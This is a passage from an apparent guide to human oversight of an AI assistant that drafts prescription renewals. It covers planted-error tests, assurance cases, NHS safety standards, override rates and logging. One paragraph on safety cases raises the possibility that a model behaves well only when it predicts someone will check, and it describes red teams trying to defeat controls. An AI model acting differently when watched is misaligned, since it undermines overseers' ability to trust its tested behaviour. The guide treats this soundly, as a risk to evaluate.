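The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, though the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The two studies also differed in what they counted, so a decline limited to very small growths would have shown up in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

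Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, likewise concludes that current studies can't establish how large or lasting it is. The risk could be greater for the clinic group than in colonoscopy, because a doctor using AI still performs the whole examination, while someone reviewing drafted renewals may stop making prescribing decisions from scratch.

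### Where clinicians with AI made fewer errors

AI can mislead clinicians when it is wrong and still improve their work overall. In the CORA study, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the system's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

The largest example from everyday care is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which checks their notes and decisions as they work. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician until they acknowledge it, though the clinician still makes every decision.

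Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

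A later randomised trial at Penda tested almost the same tool with 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that clinicians with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of patients in the other group, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The trial found no measurable benefit to patients, though it could have missed a modest one.

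Both studies also show how often clinicians disregard good advice. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who saw red alerts left the problems unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. They had to acknowledge each alert but could do so without acting on it. The share of problems left unresolved fell after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers.

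Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the later trial, which added no incentives to use the tool. The experts rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts judged that 716 of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. At least 634 of those involved advice the experts had rated as safe and appropriate, so the main problem was clinicians not fully following good advice, the opposite of automation bias.

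AI has also helped with narrow visual tasks. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists adopted a harmful error from the AI in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so it misled the pathologists in about one in ten of the cases where it could have. They still did much better than the doctors who reviewed patient messages.

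The main difference between Penda's tool and the clinic group's assistant is whether a person or the AI decides first. At Penda, the clinician decides and the AI checks the decision, so if the AI misses a mistake, the patient is usually no worse off than without the tool. The clinic group's assistant decides before a person checks it, and any mistake that person misses goes to the pharmacy. Penda's results support using AI to check clinicians' decisions, but they aren't evidence that clinicians catch an AI's errors.

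The studies also have different uses. Average accuracy can help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool, but to judge whether human override works, the hospital needs to know what clinicians do when the tool is wrong. A tool that is rarely wrong can have high average accuracy even if nobody ever corrects its errors.

### Running a planted-error test

The clinic group can measure its reviewers' catch rate with a planted-error test, in which it puts known errors among the ordinary drafts and counts how many get through. Counting the errors reviewers find in ordinary drafts doesn't give the rate, because the group doesn't know how many they miss.

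The errors should resemble the assistant's own. A good source is the drafts it got wrong in earlier testing, since errors that staff invent may be too obvious. Some should be omissions, such as a second drug left out of a summary. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, points out that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Reviewers should be able to find each error from the information on their screen. If they can't, the fault is in the screen, and the group should record it separately.

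Reviewers should work at their normal pace, with the usual interruptions. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts in the patient-message study and in half the cases for one group in the Pakistani trial, but the assistant's error rate is only 1%. People searching for something rare tend to miss it more often, so a test with many errors could make reviewers look better than they are. If the clinic group planted 50 errors a month for two months, the share of faulty drafts would rise only from 1% to about 1.5%.

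The test also has to be blind. Reviewers can agree to the tests at the start of the year, but they shouldn't know when they will happen, or they may read more carefully that week. Each faulty draft should have a correct counterpart for a similar fictional patient, so that a reviewer who recognises that a patient is fictional can't conclude that the draft is wrong. Reviewing the extra 200 drafts would take about ten hours at three minutes each.

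None of the planted errors may reach a patient. The group could begin in an isolated copy of its system, like the test environment for patient messages in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*. This is the safest option, but reviewers will know they are in a test. For the live test, the group should use fictional patients and never alter a real patient's draft. The following safeguards would protect real patients:

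- the prescribing system blocks every order for a fictional patient before it reaches a pharmacy, even if a reviewer approves it
- a coordinator tries out this block before the test and accounts for every planted draft each day
- the fictional patients' phone numbers ring at the coordinator's desk, in case a reviewer calls
- the coordinator stops the test if real requests start to fall behind

The group scores each draft by what would have reached the patient. If a reviewer corrects the spelling but leaves the wrong dose, that counts as a miss.

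### Counting needless overrides

A reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every error, but patients would wait for drugs they need. The group must therefore also count how often reviewers reject or wrongly change correct drafts. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 drafts, 100 of which contain significant errors.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 20 |
| Correct drafts needlessly rejected or changed | 396 | 436 |
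| Total overrides | 456 | 456 |
| Override rate | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Errors reaching patients | 40 | 80 |

Reviewers on both teams reject or change the same share of all outputs (the override rate), but Team B misses twice as many errors. A hospital that monitors only the override rate could not detect this difference.

Real usage figures are just as hard to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so many drafts probably went unused because nobody was going to reply, rather than because someone had carefully rejected them.

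### How precise the result is

Suppose the clinic group's reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. If p is the share they caught and n is the number planted, an approximate 95% interval is:

**p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

With these figures, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points. The Wilson method, which is slightly more accurate, gives an interval of roughly 50% to 69%. At those rates, between 31 and 50 of the group's 100 monthly errors would reach patients.

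The result is therefore consistent with a catch rate of 60% but doesn't show that the rate is at least 60%. Reviewers would have to catch about 70 of the 100 errors for the interval to start at 60%. The group would need about 370 planted errors to narrow the margin of error to 5 percentage points.

Catch rates for smaller categories of error are much less certain. If 20 of the planted errors were omissions and reviewers caught 6, the catch rate for omissions would be 30%, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. The group should still report this figure, because an overall rate of 60% could hide a serious weakness in catching omissions.

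The calculation also treats the errors as independent, but one person reviews many of them. Three reviewers with catch rates of 80%, 60% and 40% would average 60% if they shared the work equally. If the best reviewer is away, the average falls to 50%. The group should therefore test everyone who reviews drafts, including temporary staff.

### Comparing the remedies

If the catch rate is too low, the group has several ways to raise it, though few have strong evidence.

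| Remedy | Evidence so far | Possible use in the renewal service |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Indirect and mixed | Blood thinners and other high-risk drugs |
| Highlighting uncertainty | One positive randomised trial | All drafts, after testing on the assistant's own errors |
| Linking to sources | Helps with right answers, may harm with wrong ones | Original test results next to the draft |
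| Limiting workload | Indirect | A daily maximum for each reviewer |
| Rotation and practice without AI | Mostly proposals | Regular sessions without drafts |

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Penda's tool works this way, which may partly explain why it helped. But the physicians in the CORA study also answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the decisions where CORA was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. The clinic group would also lose most of the time its assistant saves if reviewers had to work out every renewal first, so it makes sense to reserve this step for drugs that can do serious harm.

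Highlighting uncertainty has the most direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for its advice on each case, both based on the average judgment of three other language models. Physicians with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so if the two trials are comparable, the extra information recovered roughly half the loss.

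The signals may work less well in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors, and the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When an assistant misreads a scanned letter, other models may misread it too, and the resulting green light could make the reviewer even less careful. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The clinic group should test any such signal on errors its assistant has actually made.

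In the CORA study, physicians were more likely to accept an answer when they thought a linked source supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% if they didn't. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The clinic group could reduce the risk of reviewers accepting wrong answers by having ordinary software display the latest kidney result and its date, instead of relying on the assistant to select the evidence they see.

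Careful review can catch errors if people have time for it. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. That time can cancel out the benefit of the draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would writing their own.

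Hospitals could save time by matching the amount of checking to the risk. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes brief checks for low-risk, reversible tasks, and independent reasoning or a second review when a mistake would be severe or hard to undo. It reserves forced pauses for high-risk decisions so that clinicians don't start to ignore the pauses. Nobody has tested the framework as a whole, but it fits the experience at Penda, where clinicians began to ignore alerts when the threshold was too low.

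The clinic group could measure the effect of workload by planting errors while reviewers spend two minutes on each draft, and again while they spend three. To reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 planted errors in each condition. At 50 a month, the test would take 14 months, so several clinics using the same assistant would do better to run it together.

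Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them ways to maintain their skills. Rotation is easy to try, but the group would have to make sure it doesn't leave less experienced staff to review the most dangerous drugs.

Regular practice without AI is sensible but may not be enough. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they still did some colonoscopies without it, depending on the date of the examination. Detection in those colonoscopies fell anyway. If the AI caused that fall, part-time practice didn't prevent it.

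The clinic group could still have each reviewer handle one morning's requests a month without drafts, and ask a second clinician to check a sample of the decisions. Over a year, this would show whether reviewers were getting worse at prescribing unaided. It would also keep them ready for days when the duty pharmacist suspends the assistant.

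## Combining both requirements in one assurance case

The clinic group has tested how the assistant treats insistent patients, inspected the override and measured how many planted errors its reviewers catch. No single result shows that the service is safe enough to run. An assurance case combines the results into one argument that people outside the project can examine and challenge.

### The parts of an assurance case

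An assurance case starts with a claim about one system in one setting. It breaks the claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, explains why the sub-claims together support it, and gives evidence for each. It also lists the known weaknesses, including untested assumptions and the residual risk that remains after all safety measures.

Writing this down is useful in itself. The 2020 paper *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that a safety case "helps expose existing implicit assumptions and risk acceptance judgements". For instance, the clinic group may have assumed that reviewers can always open the laboratory system. Once that assumption is in the case, somebody will ask what reviewers do when the system is down.

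*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for arguing that an AI system is safe. The developer describes the system and its setting, specifies the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, assesses the harm each part could cause alone, and finally assesses the harm they could cause together. The paper is about catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted weapons, but the steps also suit a clinic. The last step matters most for the renewal service, because the assistant's behaviour affects how carefully people review its output.

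### The NHS clinical safety standards

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has used safety cases for health software since 2009. The DCB0129 standard covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy their products. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each organisation must also assess the product in its own setting.

Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs off the system. They also require a hazard log, which records each hazard from discovery to control and monitoring. An entry for the renewal assistant might look like this, with invented results.

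| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant drafts the old dose after a bad kidney test |
| Cause | The result came as a scanned letter, which the assistant misread |
| Possible harm | The drug builds up to a toxic level |
| Controls | The screen shows the original letter, and a reviewer approves every order |
| Evidence | Reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors of this kind |
| Residual risk | About 4 in 10 of these errors still reach the pharmacy |
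| Next review | After any change to the model or the screen |

The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Newer legislation allows a full duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers, and the revised standards will probably use it. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026.

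AI is one reason for the revision. Focus groups told NHS England that the standards lacked requirements for governing it. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) argues that the standards assume predictable software and do not define what evidence about an AI model belongs in a safety case. It proposes adding the output of techniques that show which inputs influenced a result. That could help with a sepsis score, but for generated text, a fluent explanation can mislead, so repeated runs and tests with planted errors provide safer evidence.

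Compliance with the standards is also poor. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Among the digital tools with usable data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither. Most of these tools were probably not AI, and some organisations may have lost track of their documents. But nobody monitors compliance centrally, so a hospital can't assume that a product already used elsewhere has a safety case.

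### Three kinds of safety argument

Suppose somebody has to argue that a robber will not steal a diamond. Clymer and colleagues use this analogy to separate the arguments a developer can make about AI. The robber might be an infant, who is incapable of the theft. He might be in jail, where controls prevent it. Or he might be a person who doesn't steal, and whom the owner can trust. (They add a fourth argument for the future, in which a credible AI adviser vouches for the system.)

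The clinic group can't argue that its assistant is incapable of causing harm, because an assistant that drafts doses can draft a wrong one. It can instead use human override to support the argument that the assistant is under control, and alignment to support the argument that it can be trusted.

These two arguments need different evidence. For control, Clymer and colleagues assume the worst about the model. A red team of testers looks for the best ways to defeat the controls and tests whether any of them work. The team can test the rule that the prescribing system accepts orders only from a reviewer's login without knowing anything about the assistant's values. A human reviewer is a much less reliable control than this rule.

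To establish trust, the developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use. The model may behave worse if real requests differ from the test cases, as they might after the group takes over a clinic with many older patients. It can also fail on a rare input that no tester tried, such as a misspelt drug name that matches a different drug. A very capable model might behave well only when it predicts that somebody will check. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling out this last possibility will probably require fundamental research advances.

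### Whether controls can stop harm that builds up

Williams and colleagues argue that control alone is insufficient for therapy chatbots because filters on single messages miss harms that build up over weeks. They conclude that developers need the argument from trust, which they concede is the one the field is least equipped to make.

That reasoning holds for filters that read one message at a time, but other controls can use a patient's whole history. For the patient who asks for sleeping tablets five days early every month, ordinary software can add up the days of supply and hold any order that would take the surplus past 14 days. It would stop the third early renewal, which would bring the surplus to 15 days.

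This works because someone can define the harm as a number. Dependence on a chatbot is much harder to define. Software could flag anyone who chats for more than ten hours a week, but it would also flag people getting through a bad month and miss someone who has stopped calling friends. A clinician could read each user's full history instead, but at 20 minutes per user per month, reviewing 1,000 users would take about 333 hours a month, or two full-time clinicians, and the reviews might still come too late.

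So the claim holds for harms that nobody can yet measure, but not for those that software can count. The argument from trust also requires measurement, because a developer that can't detect growing dependence can't demonstrate that training prevented it. The standard that Williams and colleagues propose also includes oversight during use, which is a control, so their case for trust already depends partly on people being able to notice and correct harm.

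### The renewal assistant's case

Suppose an audit found that 25 significant errors a month reached patients when the group's clinicians wrote every renewal themselves. The group adopts that figure as its limit, but 40 a month reach patients under the present service. The developer then offers an update that halves the assistant's error rate to 0.5%, and the group drafts an assurance case for the update.

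The main claim is that when the updated assistant drafts renewals for adult patients and a reviewer approves each one, no more than 25 significant errors a month will reach patients. The group supports this claim with five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5% of drafts contain a significant error | Trust | Clinicians marked 2,000 drafts and found 10 errors | The true rate could be about 0.3% to 0.9% |
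| The assistant gives in to at most 1 in 100 unsafe requests | Trust | 2 failures in 775 test cases | All the cases were in English |
| No order leaves without a reviewer's approval | Control | An inspector tried to send one and failed | The reviewer may not have read the draft |
| Reviewers catch at least 60% of errors | Control | They caught 60 of 100 planted errors | The errors came from the old version |
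| Staff can stop the assistant safely | Control | A one-day drill | The drill took place on a quiet day |

The case succeeds on the point estimates, but the evidence is also compatible with a service that is well over the limit. Fifty errors a month with a catch rate of 60% leaves 20 uncaught, which is under the limit. However, both estimates rest on small counts, 10 errors in 2,000 drafts and 60 caught out of 100. Combining the two uncertainties gives a range of roughly 10 to 39 uncaught errors a month.

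### Why the two results depend on each other

The sample size is a problem for the fourth sub-claim, but a worse one is that the group measured the catch rate on the old version's errors. Suppose 50 of the old version's 100 monthly errors were obvious and 50 were subtle, and reviewers caught 45 of the obvious ones and 15 of the subtle ones, for a total of 60.

The update removes 40 obvious errors but only 10 subtle ones. If reviewers work as before, they catch 9 of the 10 remaining obvious errors and 12 of the 40 remaining subtle ones, so their catch rate falls to 42%.

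Because errors are rarer, reviewers also come to trust the assistant and read faster. They then catch 5 of the obvious errors and 5 of the subtle ones.

| | Errors drafted | Errors caught | Catch rate | Reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| After it, if the catch rate held | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 |
| After it, with a larger share of subtle errors | 50 | 21 | 42% | 29 |
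| After it, with reviewers also less careful | 50 | 10 | 20% | 40 |

In the last row, patients are no safer than before the update. The figures are invented, and a real fall might be smaller, but the assurance case as written would not reveal it.

Multiplying the two rates is still correct, provided both describe the same set of errors. The group can work out how much the catch rate may fall before the claim fails:

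**catch rate needed = 1 − (limit ÷ errors drafted)**

If there are 50 errors and no more than 25 may reach patients, reviewers must catch at least 50% of the errors. If they catch less than 20%, more errors would reach patients than before the update.

The assistant and its reviewers can also fail together, for example when a blood test is missing from the record they both rely on. Improving either one separately would not help in such cases.

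The group should therefore repeat the planted-error test with the new version's own mistakes before it claims any benefit from the update. At an error rate of 0.5%, clinicians would have to check about 20,000 ordinary drafts to find 100 mistakes, which would take 667 hours at two minutes per draft. The group could collect mistakes faster by using difficult test cases or sharing them with other clinics, provided the mix of errors resembles what its reviewers see in practice.

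### Whether one requirement can replace the other

Some people think strong alignment evidence should be enough to drop case-by-case review. Jia and colleagues come closest to this position, since they would let AI act alone on cases that meet defined criteria. The best argument for it is that as errors become rare, review prevents fewer of them for the time it takes and may even cause harm. Suppose the assistant made only 5 significant errors a month. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would spend 333 hours to stop 3 of them. If they also introduced a harmful mistake into one in every 2,000 correct drafts, they would add about 5 errors and leave patients worse off.

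It is hard to show that the assistant is that good, because demonstrating an error rate no higher than 0.05% takes about 6,000 independent tests without a failure. Such evidence can justify dropping approval for each renewal of a hay fever tablet, but staff must still be able to cancel a renewal or switch the assistant off when something happens that the tests did not cover. Pan and colleagues would never delegate some tasks, including high-stakes judgements that are hard to verify or could cause irreversible harm.

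Others would accept weak alignment evidence if a person approves every output. Their best argument is that nobody can fully predict how an assistant will behave with real patients, so a clinic has to begin with supervised use, much as a hospital does with a new doctor. Demanding strong evidence first would prevent the clinic from ever collecting it. Some controls, such as the reviewer's login, also work whatever the model's values are.

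Human review catches only a share of errors, so it doesn't cap the number that get through. If a badly aligned update raised the assistant's error rate to 5% at 10,000 requests a month, reviewers who still caught 60% of the errors would miss 200 a month. Override can therefore compensate for thin alignment evidence during a short trial with few patients and close supervision, but not at that volume.

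The third position is that a system always needs both alignment and human override. A reviewer can respond to situations that nobody anticipated when writing the tests, and good training still works when the reviewer is tired by the thousandth draft of the day. This is the most convincing position for the renewal assistant, but some systems don't need both. Software that only displays a kidney result needs to be accurate, and testing its values would add nothing.

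Systems that prepare or take clinical actions should have both evidence of alignment and human override, in proportions that can vary. When a mistake would be mild and reversible, the group can accept better evidence in place of approving individual cases, but it should keep the power to stop the system.

### Cases for a particular level of authority

Liu and Liu build this kind of trade into an "autonomy safety case", which ties a system's authority to evidence from the particular deployment and to the residual risks. Such a case would claim that the renewal assistant may renew 30 listed drugs alone, at this group, for adults with a recent kidney test, whereas an ordinary case might claim only that the assistant is safe. The group would need evidence about a thirty-first drug before adding it, and could withdraw one drug without affecting the rest.

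*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* applies a similar idea to individual patients. An unchanged system can become unsuitable for a patient whose condition changes, so the paper's "trajectory safety case" assesses whether delegation is still justified for that patient. The case must state when the system's authority should shrink or end, and who is responsible for responding. It also requires a record of important actions and unfinished tasks that survives software updates and handovers. If the system had told a patient to expect a blood test, for example, its replacement would need a record of that.

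Both proposals make it easier to withdraw authority in small steps, which a single verdict on the product does not allow. There is no evidence yet that either prevents harm, and Liu and Liu themselves call for independent evaluation of the burden and the effects on care. A group with three reviewers may struggle to maintain one good assurance case, let alone one for every task.

American hospitals have more practical material from the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In 2024 it published a draft assurance guide and a model card, a standard form on which developers state a product's intended use, test results and known risks. In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on using AI. It covers governance, assessment of risk and bias, continuing monitoring and confidential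 reports of safety events. A hospital could use all of this as evidence in an assurance case, but it would still have to write the argument that connects the evidence to a claim about its own patients.

### Who should check the case

The clinic group should treat the developer's case as a starting point, because the developer knows the assistant best but also has the most to gain from a favourable case. Under the NHS standards, the group would at least get to read that case, because the manufacturer must share its safety case report with the organisation deploying the product. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the international risk standard for medical devices requires manufacturers to disclose only residual risks, for example in the instructions, and not the analysis behind them. A buyer outside England should therefore ask for that analysis in the contract.

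The group's own case also needs to be reviewed by someone who did not write it. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists both developing and reviewing the key documents as assurance tasks. In a small organisation, one safety officer could do both for the same product.

A second reader may still miss what the safety case leaves out. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator weigh it against the safety case as in a trial. For the renewal assistant, a pharmacist from another organisation might spend a week trying to show that more than 25 errors a month reach patients, probably starting with the fourth sub-claim. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund this work so that the critics have as much expertise as the developer. Clinics using the same assistant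 could also share the cost.

One American proposal would require far less checking. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would let states license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that prescribes without supervision. If a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The deadline would protect companies from slow officials, but an understaffed agency could license a product whose case nobody outside the company had examined. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

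### How cases fail

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

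The clinic group could make the same mistake after a year without a serious complaint. The lack of complaints is weak evidence because patients rarely notice a wrong renewal. Before any testing, the group can guard against this by writing next to each sub-claim the result that would disprove it. For the fourth sub-claim, that result might be reviewers catching fewer than 50 of 100 planted errors.

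Evidence can also go out of date while the document stays the same. The group's catch rate was accurate for the old version but no longer applied after the update. Clymer and colleagues want each approval to cover a fixed period and auditors to revoke it as soon as new evidence invalidates the case. The group can prepare by recording the software version, date and reviewers beside every result, so that anyone can see which sub-claims an update affects.

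Finally, an assurance case can be complete on paper without anyone having tested it. Oskrochi and colleagues counted a tool as assured if the organisation held the right reports. That was reasonable for a survey of thousands of tools, but even the 17.3% with both reports may include arguments that nobody has tested. An inspector can go further by trying a few controls from the hazard log. If one listed control is that the reviewer's screen shows every scanned letter, the inspector can open ten drafts for patients who have a scanned letter. If the letter is missing from three, the control has failed, and the group has to correct both the screen and the case.

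## Keeping both requirements true after launch

An assurance case describes the renewal service as it was when the clinic group tested it. Within a year, the assistant may be running on a different language model and a new reviewer may have joined, so the group has to keep checking that the case still describes the service its patients use.

### What changes after approval

A system's behaviour can change after launch if the developer replaces the underlying model or rewrites its instructions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's behaviour can also change without being modified, because of changes in patients, clinical practice, coding systems or data from other systems.

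Suppose 2,000 of the group's 10,000 monthly requests come from patients with poor kidney function. The assistant makes significant errors in 3% of drafts for these patients and 0.5% of drafts for everyone else, which gives 60 + 40 = 100 errors a month. If the group's patients get older and 3,000 of the 10,000 requests come from patients with poor kidney function, the total rises to 90 + 35 = 125, even though the software hasn't changed. At a catch rate of 60%, 50 errors would reach patients each month instead of 40.

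Staff and their habits change too. A new reviewer may not know that the assistant tends to miss scanned letters, and an experienced one may have started approving drafts at a glance. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (Armoundas and Singh, 2026) uses "human drift" for changes in how people use a device, including uses its maker never intended. It recommends separate plans for changes to the product and changes in its use. The clinic group would need a plan for changes in use before it gave each reviewer more drafts or began using the assistant for children.

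### What to log

When a renewal goes wrong, the log should let an investigator work out where the error entered and why nobody stopped it.

| Item logged for each case | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether the group had tested this version, and which other patients it affected |
| Input, including test results and retrieved documents | Whether the assistant had the information it needed |
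| Full output | Whether the assistant used that information |
| Reviewer and what the screen showed | Whether the reviewer was qualified and could have seen the error |
| Time spent | Whether the reviewer could have read the draft |
| Decision and any edits | Whether the assistant or the reviewer introduced the error |
| Reason for the decision | Whether reviewers keep correcting the same fault |

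Suppose a patient with failing kidneys goes into hospital after taking a drug at the old dose. If the kidney result is missing from the assistant's input, the laboratory feed may have failed, and retraining the assistant won't help. If the result is in the input but not in the draft, the failure was in the assistant. If the result is in the draft and a reviewer approved it after 12 seconds, the investigator should find out how many drafts that reviewer had to review that day.

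Some of these items are less reliable than others. A long review time may only mean that the reviewer took a phone call with the draft open. The reasons staff give are also weak evidence if busy staff always pick the first option on a menu.

Armoundas and Singh also propose logging the random seed and other settings that affect the model's wording, so that investigators can reproduce a harmful output. Reproducing it may be impossible if the supplier hides those settings or has retired the model, so the group should save the output itself.

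According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the aim of record-keeping should be to reconstruct what happened rather than to accumulate defensive paperwork. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. Harm from a wrong dose can take longer than that to appear, so the clinic group should keep its logs for as long as it keeps the prescriptions.

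### Planned changes and rollback

Armoundas and Singh match five recurring risks with controls before and after launch. In simplified form, they are:

| Risk | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that vary | Declare limits and the points where a person can override | Log cases, track instability, require sign-off for high-impact actions |
| Changes in patients or data | Test plausible changes and set alert thresholds | Run automatic checks and investigate alerts |
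| Worse performance for some groups | Set a minimum standard for each group | Compare groups and correct disparities |
| Weak human oversight | Define what the reviewer controls and test whether it works | Measure override rates and review near misses |
| Faulty updates | Fix the tests, pass marks and conditions for rollback | Release only after a pass, then watch for a decline |

The controls for updates belong in a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer agrees with the regulator in advance. The manufacturer sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. Once the FDA has authorised a device with such a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

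A plan for the renewal assistant might allow a newer model if it fails no more than 3 of 775 test cases with insistent patients. The plan would not cover letting the assistant renew drugs on its own, because that would change what the product is for. A developer that buys its model from another company will struggle to describe the next version in advance, so the plan's protection depends heavily on its tests.

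The pass mark usually includes a non-inferiority margin, the most by which a new version may do worse than the old one and still pass. The assistant's error rate is 1%, so a margin of half a percentage point would allow errors to rise by half, or 50 more a month. Five updates in a row that each used the full margin could raise the error rate to 3.5% without failing a test. The group should therefore compare each new version with both the previous one and the one it originally approved.

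Rollback means returning to an earlier version when an update makes things worse. The developer has to keep the old model, its instructions and its retrieval settings together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions.

### When the override rate falls

Armoundas and Singh suggest override rates as a measure of oversight, and several other reviews recommend monitoring them. Published figures are of little help in interpreting these rates. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, but only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts. The rates ranged from 12% to 38% and were for predictive software, not generated drafts.

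Suppose the clinic group's reviewers rejected or changed 8% of drafts at launch and 3% six months later. The drop could mean that the assistant has improved, as the developer says, or that reviewers have stopped checking the drafts, as the medical director worries.

| | At launch | If the assistant improved | If reviewers stopped looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant errors drafted | 100 | 40 | 100 |
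| Errors caught | 60 | 24 | 20 |
| Other drafts rejected or changed | 740 | 276 | 280 |
| Override rate | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Errors reaching patients | 40 | 16 | 80 |

The override rate combines three quantities:

**override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × rate of overriding sound drafts**

The group can't work out any of the three from the total alone. Here, more than 90% of overrides involve drafts without a significant error, so the rate mostly reflects how often reviewers reword drafts or disagree on minor points. The rate could also have fallen because a new screen made reviewers type a reason for each rejection. Shorter review times wouldn't show why it fell either, since better drafts are quicker to check.

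Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. If the group plants 50 in a month, reviewers who are as careful as before should catch about 30, while reviewers who have stopped looking should catch only about 10. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so one month is enough to tell the two explanations apart, provided the planted errors resemble the current version's mistakes.

A blind second review also shows how many errors the assistant makes. A second clinician receives a random sample of 2,000 original drafts and the patients' full records, but not the first reviewer's decisions. If the assistant hasn't improved, the sample should contain about 20 significant errors. Suppose the second clinician finds 15 of them and the first reviewer had caught 3 of those 15, which suggests that the first reviewer catches 20% of significant errors. If the assistant has improved, the sample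 should contain about 8 significant errors, and the first reviewer should have caught most of those the second clinician finds.

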